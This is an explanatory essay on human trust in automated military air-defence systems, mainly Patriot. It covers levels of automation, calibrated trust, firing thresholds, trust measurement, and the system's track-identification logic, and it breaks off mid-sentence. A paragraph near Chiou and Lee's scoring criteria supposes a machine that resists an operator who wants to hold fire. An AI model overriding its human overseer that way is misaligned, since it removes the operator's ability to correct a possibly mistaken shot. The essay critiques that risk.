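# Human trust in military AI systems: calibrated scepticism, override mechanisms and hidden design parameters

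## What the operator of an automated weapon does

In an automated weapon, a computer does part of the work of finding, identifying and attacking a target. Soldiers have worked with such weapons for decades, especially in air defence, which means shooting down hostile aircraft and missiles. The US Army fielded its Patriot missile system in the early 1980s, and the US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from warships. Both are far older than the current wave of artificial intelligence, but their crews were early to face a problem that newer AI tools now pose for other soldiers. The computer reaches an answer faster than a person can check it, and the person has to decide whether to accept it. The crew may commit fratricide, a mistaken attack on its own or allied forces, by accepting a wrong answer, or let a missile through by rejecting a correct one.

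### A crew and one engagement

A Patriot battery travels on trucks and trailers. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a field-manual chapter from about 2000, lists its main parts as one radar, eight launchers, a power plant, an antenna mast and an engagement control station. The station is a truck-mounted cabin that holds the weapon control computer and the crew's displays. A battalion controls several batteries and has its own cabin, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles with a panel between them showing every battery's status. The director and the assistant use separate lines to the next higher headquarters, the director to discuss what an object is and the assistant to discuss engaging it.

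In the battery's cabin, a tactical control officer authorises fire and an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to the Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019). The soldier has completed a course of almost 20 weeks, which also has to cover radar and generator maintenance and basic truck driving.

In *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*, General Caine (2025) described the young crews of the two Patriot batteries that stayed at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025 to meet an Iranian missile attack. The oldest of the about 44 soldiers was a 28-year-old captain. The tactical director, a lieutenant aged 25 or 26, sat next to an early warning operator. Headquarters ordered the crews to point the batteries north. Soldiers outside turned a key that gave the lieutenant control of the missiles, and then everyone waited, expecting to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail.

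An engagement can begin with a warning from elsewhere, before the battery's own radar has detected anything. In October 2026 the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko argued in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* that late American satellite warnings force Ukraine to use more interceptors on each attack. When the radar detects an object, the system opens a track, which records the object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. The computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and marks it unknown, friendly or hostile. One input is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code. The crew can add information the system lacks, such as a report from headquarters. They must also judge whether a hostile track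 is a valid target under the rules of engagement, the orders on when a unit may fire.

If the decision is to fire, the computer sends a launch command to one of the launchers by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the missile as it leaves, the computer steers it near the target, and the missile's own seeker then finds the target. Older Patriot missiles explode close to the target, while the newer PAC-3 hits it directly. Hawley (2017) points out in *Patriot Wars* that the operator can still abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then followed Patriot for more than 35 years.

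### From manual to supervisory control

Air defence once used much less machinery. Gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at anything that threatened them, creating what *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) calls a "curtain of steel". This changed with the long-range bombers of the 1950s. Missiles cost too much to fire in such numbers, so someone had to choose the best-placed unit to fire one or two at each attacker, and coordinate the missiles with friendly fighters in the same sky. Computers first carried the messages and kept the records. Later, a command system named Missile Minder recommended which unit should take which threat. It was an early decision-support system, which is software that offers an identification, ranking or course of action that a person may accept or reject. Patriot built this kind of logic into the weapon itself.

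Automation changed the operator's work from manual control to supervisory control. Under manual control, a person moves the controls and watches what happens. Under supervisory control, the machine runs the process from moment to moment while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for spacecraft. A radio signal can take minutes or hours to arrive, so ground controllers cannot steer directly and some of the control has to be on board. Air-defence crews have a different problem, because their signals arrive almost at once but people react too slowly to keep up.

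Sheridan found that supervisors had the same five jobs across different systems: monitoring, intervening, planning, learning from experience, and "teaching" the computer, which means changing its mode, settings or software. Some of those settings are design parameters, meaning the thresholds, classification criteria, priorities and data that determine what the machine recommends. Designers and commanders set them, usually long before the soldier at the console starts work.

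The operator is the soldier who deals with individual tracks. The commander decides which mode operators use, where the launchers point and who holds the authority to fire. A tactical director does some of both jobs. A crew can have a hostile track and a ready missile and still lack permission to fire. According to Hawley, the US Air Force, not the Army crews, held the authority for any Patriot shot in 2017.

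Militaries accept this arrangement because unaided crews could not keep up. Hawley considers the details of a ballistic-missile engagement too complex, and the time too short, for a person to take part directly. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) expect hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, to reduce the time for a response towards zero.

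In a saturation attack, the enemy fires so many missiles at once that people handling them one by one would be overwhelmed. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones during roughly the first 100 hours of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, according to the US Department of War's briefing transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. That averages about 25 an hour across several countries, but the peak rate was higher, since Iran's ballistic-missile fire had fallen 86 per cent from its first-day level by the time of the briefing. Each missile or drone was a potential track that a crew would have to distinguish from friendly aircraft nearby.

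### Approval, veto and notice afterwards

Automation comes in degrees. Sheridan set out ten of them, which Hawley and colleagues adapt roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of actions | A free choice |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | A choice among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The choice to take it up or not |
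| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Waits a limited time, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Notice afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Notice on request |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person | Notice at the computer's discretion |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Nothing |

For a weapon, the differences between levels 5, 6 and 7 matter most. If the operator is distracted, the weapon does not fire at level 5, where it needs approval, but does fire at level 6, where it needs only the absence of an objection. From level 7 upwards, the operator can at best deal with the consequences after the weapon has fired.

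Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the machine recommends an engagement and fires only if a person approves, which is level 5. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it, which is nominally level 6. But in a very fast engagement the crew may not have time to veto the launch, which in practice would put them at level 7, where they find out about it when it happens.

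Rating the whole system with a single number can also be misleading, because in both modes the machine detects and classifies the object before the operator approves or vetoes the launch. A crew may therefore control the launch at level 5 but receive the identification at something closer to level 7.

Automatic mode is much easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against enemy aircraft, which are slower and share airspace with friendly ones. Hawley worked on development studies that found the mode unsuitable for conventional air threats, and when the Army first fielded Patriot, it issued guidance that units should not use the mode. Crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it.

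Officers and policy writers tend to speak of loops instead of levels. In Hawley's usage, an operator in semi-automatic mode is in the loop, because the process stops without that person, and an operator in automatic mode is on the loop, watching a process that runs by itself. Management by consent and management by exception are a similar pair of terms. Cowen and Williams favour consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time available. They define the loops differently from Hawley. For them, a person who controls only the planning of what the automation will do is "on the loop", and anyone with complete control to start or stop it is "in the loop". A Patriot operator in automatic mode with a working stop control could therefore count as in the loop by their definition but on the loop by Hawley's. A promise that a human will stay "in the loop" is hard to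 assess without knowing what action the human can take and how much time there is to take it.

### Trust and reliance

How well a crew uses its approval or veto depends partly on trust. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is the operator's behaviour in following, checking or rejecting the machine. Trust and reliance often differ. Operators may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but follow it because they are overloaded. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs the task in the conditions at hand.

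Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The conference paper *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by proposing that people become willing after weighing their attitude to the machine against the risk they perceive. This seems right for air defence, where a crew whose opinion of its computer stays the same might let it fire over empty desert but not near an air corridor.

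Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Working out the right level takes some arithmetic about errors and their consequences. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of getting it wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, often because of false alarms.

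In a civilian case of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a military case, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Hawley lists misuse by the Patriot crews as a major contributor. Psychologists call one form of misuse automation bias, which means following a machine, or waiting for its alert, despite available evidence to the contrary.

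As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Algorithm aversion is the corresponding bias, in which people reject a machine's advice although it is more reliable than their own judgement. In air defence, Hawley warns of a hypothetical case in which operators "too closely on-the-loop" distrust the machine during a saturation attack, deny it the latitude it needs, and are overwhelmed. A real episode followed the second shootdown of 2003, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask, so in Hawley's view the order made Patriot effectively unusable. No more missiles came, so the order did no harm. It is debatable whether this was disuse, since the system had just destroyed two friendly aircraft, but the order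 would have been judged very differently if Iraq had fired again.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use* that operators often under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much. The same person can make both errors, so simply telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, is likely to replace one error with the other.

### The job that automation leaves over

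Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. According to Hawley and colleagues, this happens when designers automate everything they can. People are left with the functions that were too hard or too expensive to automate, which usually include catching the machine's errors.

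The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the results the "ironies of automation". A person monitoring the system needs a high level of expertise to know what correct behaviour looks like. But if anyone could specify correct behaviour completely, a computer would carry it out faster and more reliably than a person. People are therefore most useful in ambiguous and unforeseen cases, which are the hardest to train for because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

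Meanwhile, automation removes much of the skill and awareness that such cases demand. Operators who seldom run an engagement by hand lose the skill. Bainbridge suspected that the automated systems of her day were "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work manually, and she wondered where their successors would learn those skills. Operators who no longer handle the tracks also know less about what is in the air, notice trouble later and take longer to step back in. Watching a quiet screen for hours is a further strain. More reliable machines do not remove the problem. Hawley and colleagues cite results by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which failures hurt performance more when the automation was more reliable.

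Expertise partly helps, because highly skilled people can keep track of a situation with less direct involvement and recover the picture faster after an interruption. But this skill takes long practice, and by Hawley's account the Army cut both training and crew experience after 1991. An automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, he writes, "a de facto fully automated system". He still sees a need for an operator, because the automation he knew met situations it could not handle, and somebody had to be there to deal with them, even if that person was badly placed to notice them.

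## How much trust a machine's recommendation deserves

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Researchers judge whether operators trust a machine too much or too little by comparing that trust with what the machine can do. Lee and See draw this comparison as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

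An operator's trust can match a machine's capability on average and still be a poor guide to when to rely on it. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 60 per cent under jamming, while its operator expects 80 per cent and 75 per cent. If the two conditions are equally common, the operator's average estimate is correct, but the operator trusts the classifier far too much under jamming. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

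Trust also varies in how specific it is. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts each function or mode according to its own record. A good record against ballistic missiles is a poor guide to how well a system recognises aircraft. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, argue that confidence from Patriot's earlier successes contributed to its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. With high temporal specificity, trust also changes from moment to moment, for instance when jamming starts.

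How well people adjust their trust depends on what they know about the machine. Lee and See sort this knowledge into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. If a Patriot crew knew only the system's hit rate, it would have little basis for judging the system's recommendations when the targets changed. Knowing why development studies had found automatic mode unsuitable for aircraft would also give the crew a reason to be careful.

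Suspicious people are not necessarily better at judging how much to trust a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the rest detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but they call for more research.

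Razin and Alexander reject maximum trust as a design goal because it would produce overtrust. Vendors and contractors generally gain from high trust whether or not the system deserves it, so Razin and Alexander want testers to assess trust and trustworthiness separately.

### When to fire

Lee and See's graph does not give a figure for any particular shot. Decision theory does, once somebody has put a price on each mistake. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, given everything the crew knows. Let C_friend be the cost of shooting a friend, and C_miss the cost of sparing an attacker. If the crew fires, the chance of hitting a friend is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_friend. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice when holding fire would cost more, which works out as:

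p > C_friend / (C_friend + C_miss)

If shooting a target that isn't hostile would be as bad as sparing an attacker, the crew should fire when p, the probability that the track is hostile, is above 50 per cent. If shooting wrongly would be nine times as bad, for example because the track could be an airliner and only an empty field is under threat, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. If sparing an attacker would be nine times as bad, as with a possible missile heading for a crowded barracks, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and the crew should fire even at some tracks that are probably not hostile.

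In the formula, the machine's evidence affects p, while the stakes set the threshold for p. People easily confuse the two when they talk about trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a related idea, "trust satisficing", which means aiming for enough trust to do the job. The amount required changes with the demands of the mission, even if the machine stays the same.

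How bad each outcome would be is a matter of judgement, and the soldier at the console is rarely the right person to make that judgement in the middle of an engagement. Rules of engagement may forbid a shot that the formula would allow, and the formula leaves out the option of waiting. A crew whose p is close to the threshold should look for more evidence if it has time, because one more reading could change the decision. If no likely reading would move p across the threshold, waiting only uses up time.

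### The same machine on two days

To find p, the crew needs both the machine's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of all tracks in the sky that are hostile. In an invented example, a classifier catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, all of which are friendly. It handles 1,000 tracks on a quiet day and another 1,000 during a heavy attack.

| | Quiet day | Heavy attack |
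|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 2 | 200 |
| Friendly tracks | 998 | 800 |
| Hostile tracks flagged, on average | 1.98 | 198 |
| Friendly tracks flagged, on average | 9.98 | 8 |
| Chance that a flagged track is hostile | about 17% | about 96% |
| Chance that an unflagged track is hostile | about 1 in 49,000 | about 1 in 400 |

The classifier is 99 per cent accurate on both days, but a "hostile" flag deserves much less trust on the quiet day. There are so many friendly tracks that day that a 1 per cent error rate produces about ten false flags, compared with two real ones. A decision not to flag a track deserves less trust during the attack, when it is more than 100 times as likely to be wrong. An operator who always trusted the classifier to the same degree would therefore trust it too much or too little in at least one of these cases.

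Under the firing formula, firing at 17 per cent makes sense only if sparing an attacker would be more than about five times as bad as shooting a friend. At 96 per cent, it makes sense unless shooting the friend would be almost 25 times as bad as sparing the attacker.

Crews do not know the base rate exactly, and small differences matter when hostile tracks are rare. If 10 in 1,000 tracks are hostile instead of 2, the chance that a flag is right rises from 17 to 50 per cent. Crews can still use the arithmetic to work out how high the base rate must be before accepting a flag is the better choice. If wrongly accepting a flag is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold is 1 hostile track in 100. Intelligence reports and the schedule of friendly flights may well show whether tonight's rate reaches that threshold, even if nobody can say whether it is 3 in 100 or 6.

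The error rates are also uncertain, because they come from tests. According to Razin and Alexander, Patriot's testing before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features that had not appeared in the tests.

Even a perfect test record of that size would have left a lot of uncertainty about the system's error rate. A system that misidentified 1 friendly aircraft in 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without a mistake. Over 20,000 sorties, the same error rate would produce 200 misidentifications. This calculation assumes that the tests resembled the war, but they only partly did.

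### What a second source adds

A crew with a doubtful flag can look for another source of information. Suppose that an independent check, one whose mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, reads "not friendly" for 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of friendly ones. The check is less accurate than the classifier, but it makes a great difference on the quiet day.

Over 100 quiet days, the classifier flags 198 hostile tracks and 998 friendly ones. The check reads "not friendly" for about 188 of the hostile tracks but only about 50 of the friendly ones, so a flagged track with that reading has a 79 per cent chance of being hostile. The check reads "friendly" for the other 10 hostile tracks and 948 friendly ones, which puts the chance at about 1 per cent. If engaging a friendly track is as bad as failing to engage a hostile one, the crew should hold fire on the flag alone and use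 the check to decide which flagged tracks to engage.

During the heavy attack, the same check matters less. A "not friendly" reading raises the chance from 96 per cent to nearly 100, which would seldom change a decision. A "friendly" reading lowers it to 57 per cent, which is a reason to look again. But the crew should still fire if there is no time to do so and the two mistakes are equally bad.

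These results depend on the check being independent of the classifier. Suppose instead that both use the same track, and that the track is faulty because it combines data from two different aircraft. Whatever made the classifier wrong is then likely to make the check wrong too. Say the check now reads "not friendly" for 94 per cent of the friendly tracks that the classifier has wrongly flagged and, as before, for 95 per cent of the hostile ones. On the quiet day, a "not friendly" reading leaves the chance that the track is hostile at about 17 per cent, and a "friendly" reading reduces it only to about 14 per cent.

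An ordinary test could easily miss the problem. The classifier wrongly flags only 1 per cent of friendly tracks, so the check could fail on nearly all of those tracks and still be wrong about just 5 per cent of friendly tracks overall. To find out whether the check is useful, testers have to try it on the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

Two soldiers who agree after looking at the same track on two consoles may be relying on a single source. Asking the computer again, or rereading an IFF result that the classifier has already taken into account, has the same weakness. Calling a headquarters that knows where friendly aircraft are flying is a better check, provided its picture does not come from the same radar.

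Outside knowledge makes people valuable as a check, but it also makes it harder to automate the choice between person and machine. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, studied systems in which a separate model assigns each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Assigning cases correctly becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when the person relies on information that the system cannot observe. For example, the model would have no basis for deferring to a lieutenant who had just heard about a returning aircraft by telephone.

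### How researchers measure trust

Researchers need to measure operators' trust to find out whether it is calibrated. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures for AI and autonomous systems. The oldest method is to ask people. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) presents a widely used questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed for the US Air Force. Wang and colleagues adapted it in 2009 for a simulated combat identification aid, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reproduces their items. Some are general, such as "I am wary of the aid." Others separately measure trust in a blue light to indicate soldiers and in a red light to indicate terrorists. These items are much more useful for calibration because the two lights can deserve very different levels of trust.

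To assess whether trust is calibrated, researchers need to measure both how much people trust a machine and how well it performs. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured both in a study of 418 people in the UK who were not chosen for medical expertise. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's prediction, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The researchers compared participants' ratings with the AI's actual performance on those cases. They told some participants more than others about the system beforehand, but only a warning about its limitations, such as the effect of a slight rotation or blur, reliably affected calibration on individual cases.

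Practice did not improve calibration, but only the researchers had the true diagnoses, so participants could not learn which predictions had been wrong. An air-defence crew that seldom finds out what its tracks really were would have the same difficulty. Participants also struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy, so separate questions about these might not measure different things.

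Other researchers measure behaviour. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the machine's. The switching rate is how often a person who first answered alone and disagreed with the machine then adopts its answer. Switching is better evidence of the machine's influence, since a person who agrees with the machine may have reached the same conclusion independently. But measuring it requires a first answer made without the machine, and an operator with seconds to decide may never form one.

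Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers use agreement counts to measure both trust and reliance, which are different concepts. An operator may agree with a machine because of an order or a heavy workload. Agreement is also not a good measure of appropriate reliance. If a machine is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an operator who follows it in those 90 and rejects the 10 errors agrees with it 90 per cent of the time and is right in every case. An operator who follows it in only 80 of the correct cases and in all 10 errors has the same agreement rate but is right in only 80 cases.

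Researchers can avoid this by counting separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Even then, a sensible decision can turn out badly. If both kinds of error were equally bad and there was no other evidence, a well-calibrated operator would reject every hostile flag on the quiet day and be wrong about one in six of them. During the heavy attack the same operator would accept every flag, so agreement rates of 0 and 100 per cent would both be correct.

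Checking behaviour gives a different kind of evidence. Researchers can record how often operators open the underlying data, call someone else or take over manually, and how long they take to respond. A calibrated operator should check most when p is near the firing threshold and there is time to learn something. Frequent checking may indicate distrust, but it may also mean that checking takes little time or effort.

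Several measures of trust together are more convincing than one. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, for example, crews reported low to moderate trust and also did many tasks by hand.

### The Pentagon's centre for calibrated trust

The US Department of Defense has tried to turn these methods into a standard for weapons. In 2023 it set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, with initial funding of about $20 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Kim Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, wanted common standards that companies could follow when they sold systems to the military. Carnegie Mellon acknowledged in an April 2024 announcement, *SEI and DOD Center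 To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, that there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey ran the soldier tests. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry. The weapons were mainly armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns.

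The programme began with a tabletop war game in which 13 soldiers planned attacks without robots, then with the robots the Army might have in 2030, and finally with a larger set it might have in 2040. The researchers then built a virtual environment from the game's terrain and scenarios and from mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in field exercises, and 26 soldiers tried it. They also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after exercises with simulated munitions, using body cameras and audio recorders to record how the soldiers used and talked about the machines.

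Existing questionnaires came mostly from research on civilians or on young military personnel with little field experience, so the laboratory wrote its own. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding fratricide. Mezzacappa and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer similarly.

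Three of the four groups of questions made sense. They covered whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that pointed in the wrong direction. The researchers concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

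The live-fire event came closest to testing whether trust was calibrated. Eighteen soldiers used drones to drop training rounds on fixed targets, in three groups that experienced different levels of success. If trust was calibrated, it should have differed between the groups. But the event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it managed to adjust the sights and complete a round of practice.

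Mezzacappa and colleagues call the breakdowns an important data point on trust, and soldiers probably learned something from them. But their paper is an overview of methods, written while the team was still analysing the data, and does not report whether trust rose and fell with performance. At that time, CaTE had many recordings of soldiers with armed robots but no validated questionnaire for measuring the soldiers' trust.

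### Objections to calibration as the aim

Benk and Sokol's main objection goes beyond measurement. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool's answer was well calibrated, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about.

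Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust suits "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, goals and possible outcomes, and can judge the machine against a correct answer. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable. The machine may even change what its user wants, and therefore the standard for judging it. Deciding whether to trust the machine is then only one way to deal with uncertainty. A person could also follow a rule, take a small step and see what happens, or reconsider the goal.

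Identifying a track looks like a small-world problem, because the object either is or is not an enemy aircraft. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such cases. The decision to fire is less clear-cut, because a crew may correctly identify a cheap drone as hostile and still be wrong to use one of its last interceptors on it. The formula would include this in the costs, but somebody has to notice that the supply of missiles matters, and perfectly calibrated trust in the classifier would not help with that.

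One reply is that researchers should keep calibration as the aim but define it better. Guo and colleagues (2024), whose work Benk and Sokol discuss, judge reliance against the best decision a rational person could make with the same information. This deals with the problem of sensible decisions that turn out badly. But it requires known costs and probabilities, and Benk and Sokol answer that it works only when the decision problem is already settled.

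*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) measures calibration by the improvement in performance rather than by what people feel. It uses an algorithm that learns from rewards when to rely on the AI in each kind of situation. The paper's indicator led to higher rewards in every case it examined. For this to work in air defence, someone would have to tell the algorithm which decisions were right, and a crew may not learn that until much later, if ever.

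Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, makes a military version of the large-world argument in *From Reliability to Fit*. Pfaff thinks reliability is a reasonable basis for trusting a classifier of enemy vehicles, because people can in principle verify its answers and retrain it, but a poor basis for trusting a battle plan or a prediction of what the enemy intends. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation.

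Pfaff would instead ask how well the whole group of people and machines fits its environment. Commanders would repeatedly assess whether the group presents the relevant information, produces plausible explanations and corrects itself after feedback. He compares this to trust in one's own senses, which only need to work well enough. A predator, for example, can survive some failed hunts. This approach is sensible for planning, where a staff can revise its ideas. It is much less suitable for a single shot at what may be a friendly aircraft, because the crew cannot make up for a mistaken shot by doing better next time.

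Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, propose judging a machine by how it behaves towards the people who work with it. They argue that better information will not be enough for operators in complicated situations, because people may still lack crucial facts or have too many to deal with. They want machines to have "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully. For example, a responsive machine would warn its operator when it was outside its limits, instead of leaving this to a manual.

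Chiou and Lee acknowledge the criticism that such ideas are hard to test. With Pentagon support, they are developing a scoring system with five criteria: ability, human-centredness, collaboration, awareness of context, and priorities. The priorities criterion could cause trouble in a weapon, because it requires the machine to put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the operator's own when they conflict. If the operator wants to hold fire because of something the commander's plan did not cover, a machine could score well on this criterion by resisting the one person who had noticed the problem. A warning about the machine's limits would help the crew to estimate p, which they would need to do even with a responsive machine, because it could still misidentify an aircraft.

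## How an air-defence system turns a radar track into a recommendation to fire

Unlike the classifier in the earlier examples, a real air-defence system has error rates that depend partly on settings people choose before any aircraft appears. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual cleared for public release in 1994, describes these settings and how the computer uses them. It covers defence against aircraft and predates the upgrades that let Patriot engage ballistic missiles from 1988, so today's software probably differs in places. The Army kept the numerical values in a separate classified manual, but the public one explains enough of the logic to follow a track from the first radar echo to a proposed shot.

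### Setting up the system

Before a battery can fight, its operators type values into forms on their screens. The battalion enters the data its batteries should share, such as the places to defend, the airspace zones and the criteria for identifying aircraft, and sends it to them by data link. Each battery adds local data, including its radar's position and direction. If the battalion's cabin is not yet working, the battery's crew also types in the shared data and coordinates by voice.

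Some of these entries determine what the radar can detect. Patriot's antenna does not rotate, so the battalion's operations officer chooses the direction of the greatest expected threat and the battery points its radar that way. The tactical control officer or an assistant then sets the lowest angle that the radar will search. Low-flying aircraft may pass beneath the search area if this angle is too high, and the radar wastes effort on hillsides if it is too low. The crew normally refines the angle by mapping the terrain, but can skip this when combat is imminent.

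### From echo to track

After a detection, the software sets how often the radar scans the object and what kind of signal it uses. Once the track is stable, the battery's computer reports it to the battalion's computer, which compares it with tracks from other batteries, neighbouring battalions and brigade headquarters. If the track matches one of these, the battalion's computer treats them as the same object and sends the battery the object's identification history and engagement status. Otherwise it opens a new file for the track.

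A mistake at this step affects every later step. If the computer treats two aircraft as one, it can assign one aircraft's history to the other. A battery with a badly aligned radar will report aircraft in slightly wrong places, so one aircraft may look like two. An operator at the battalion can make the computer recheck a match, but the U.S. Army manual advises against intervening under normal conditions because the software already rechecks matches periodically.

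Jamming makes this step harder because a battery may then be able to measure an aircraft's direction but not its distance. The operator sees a line on the display instead of a position. The battalion's computer can calculate the distance from where several batteries' lines cross, but it needs at least three batteries to do so reliably.

The computer also limits what the crew sees. When the battalion's computer has more tracks than it can hold, it drops the least threatening ones. Tracks reported by other units go first, followed by distant friends and distant hostiles that pose little threat.

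### From track to identity

The computer next compares the track with its stored criteria. If the aircraft gives a valid reply to Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF, the computer labels the track a "true friend". Otherwise, it adds points for each sign that the aircraft is friendly and subtracts points for each sign that it is hostile. A high enough positive score makes the track an "assumed friend", and a higher one makes it a "friend". A large enough negative score makes it "hostile", and any score in between makes it "unknown". The computer repeats the calculation every few seconds.

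Most of the criteria concern where the aircraft is or came from. The battalion marks out bounded blocks of airspace, called volumes, and labels them as friendly origin, hostile origin, restricted or prohibited. It also draws safe-passage corridors for friendly aircraft. The other criteria are speed, IFF replies, jamming and "pop-up". Pop-up means that an aircraft appears suddenly, as it might when rising from behind a hill. Jamming and pop-up count as hostile signs only if someone has authorised their use as criteria.

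Units cannot change the points for each criterion, but they can choose between three complete sets of points, for peacetime, increased alert and war. This adjusts coarsely for the base rate of hostile tracks. A score alone does not give the probability that a track is hostile.

An operator or a higher headquarters can replace the software's label for a track by hand, although a valid Mode 4 reply will still change the label to "true friend". An aircraft that replies in Mode 3, which both civilian and military aircraft use, may still be labelled unknown or hostile, and an officer may then need to relabel it as a friend.

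Crews can instead choose a manual identification mode, in which every track starts as unknown and an operator assigns each identity. The Army preferred the automatic mode, which it considered faster, more reliable and more consistent as long as units set the criteria properly. The identification mode is separate from the engagement mode, so a crew in semi-automatic engagement mode may be approving shots at tracks that only the computer has identified.

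### From identity to launch

Whether a track is eligible for automatic engagement depends on both whether it is labelled hostile and the weapons control status, which can be hold, tight or free. Higher headquarters directs the status for the battery's whole area, but individual volumes of airspace inside it can have a different status.

| Identity of the track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
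|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of friend | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Unknown | Not eligible | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Hostile | Not eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

The crew can still engage a hostile track by hand under weapons hold. They would have to relabel a friendly track as hostile before engaging it.

The computer then works out which eligible tracks threaten something that the battery is defending. A battery can store up to 16 defended places, with six active at once, and each has a priority from 1 to 8. A track takes the priority of the most important place it threatens. The computer also calculates how long the crew can wait:

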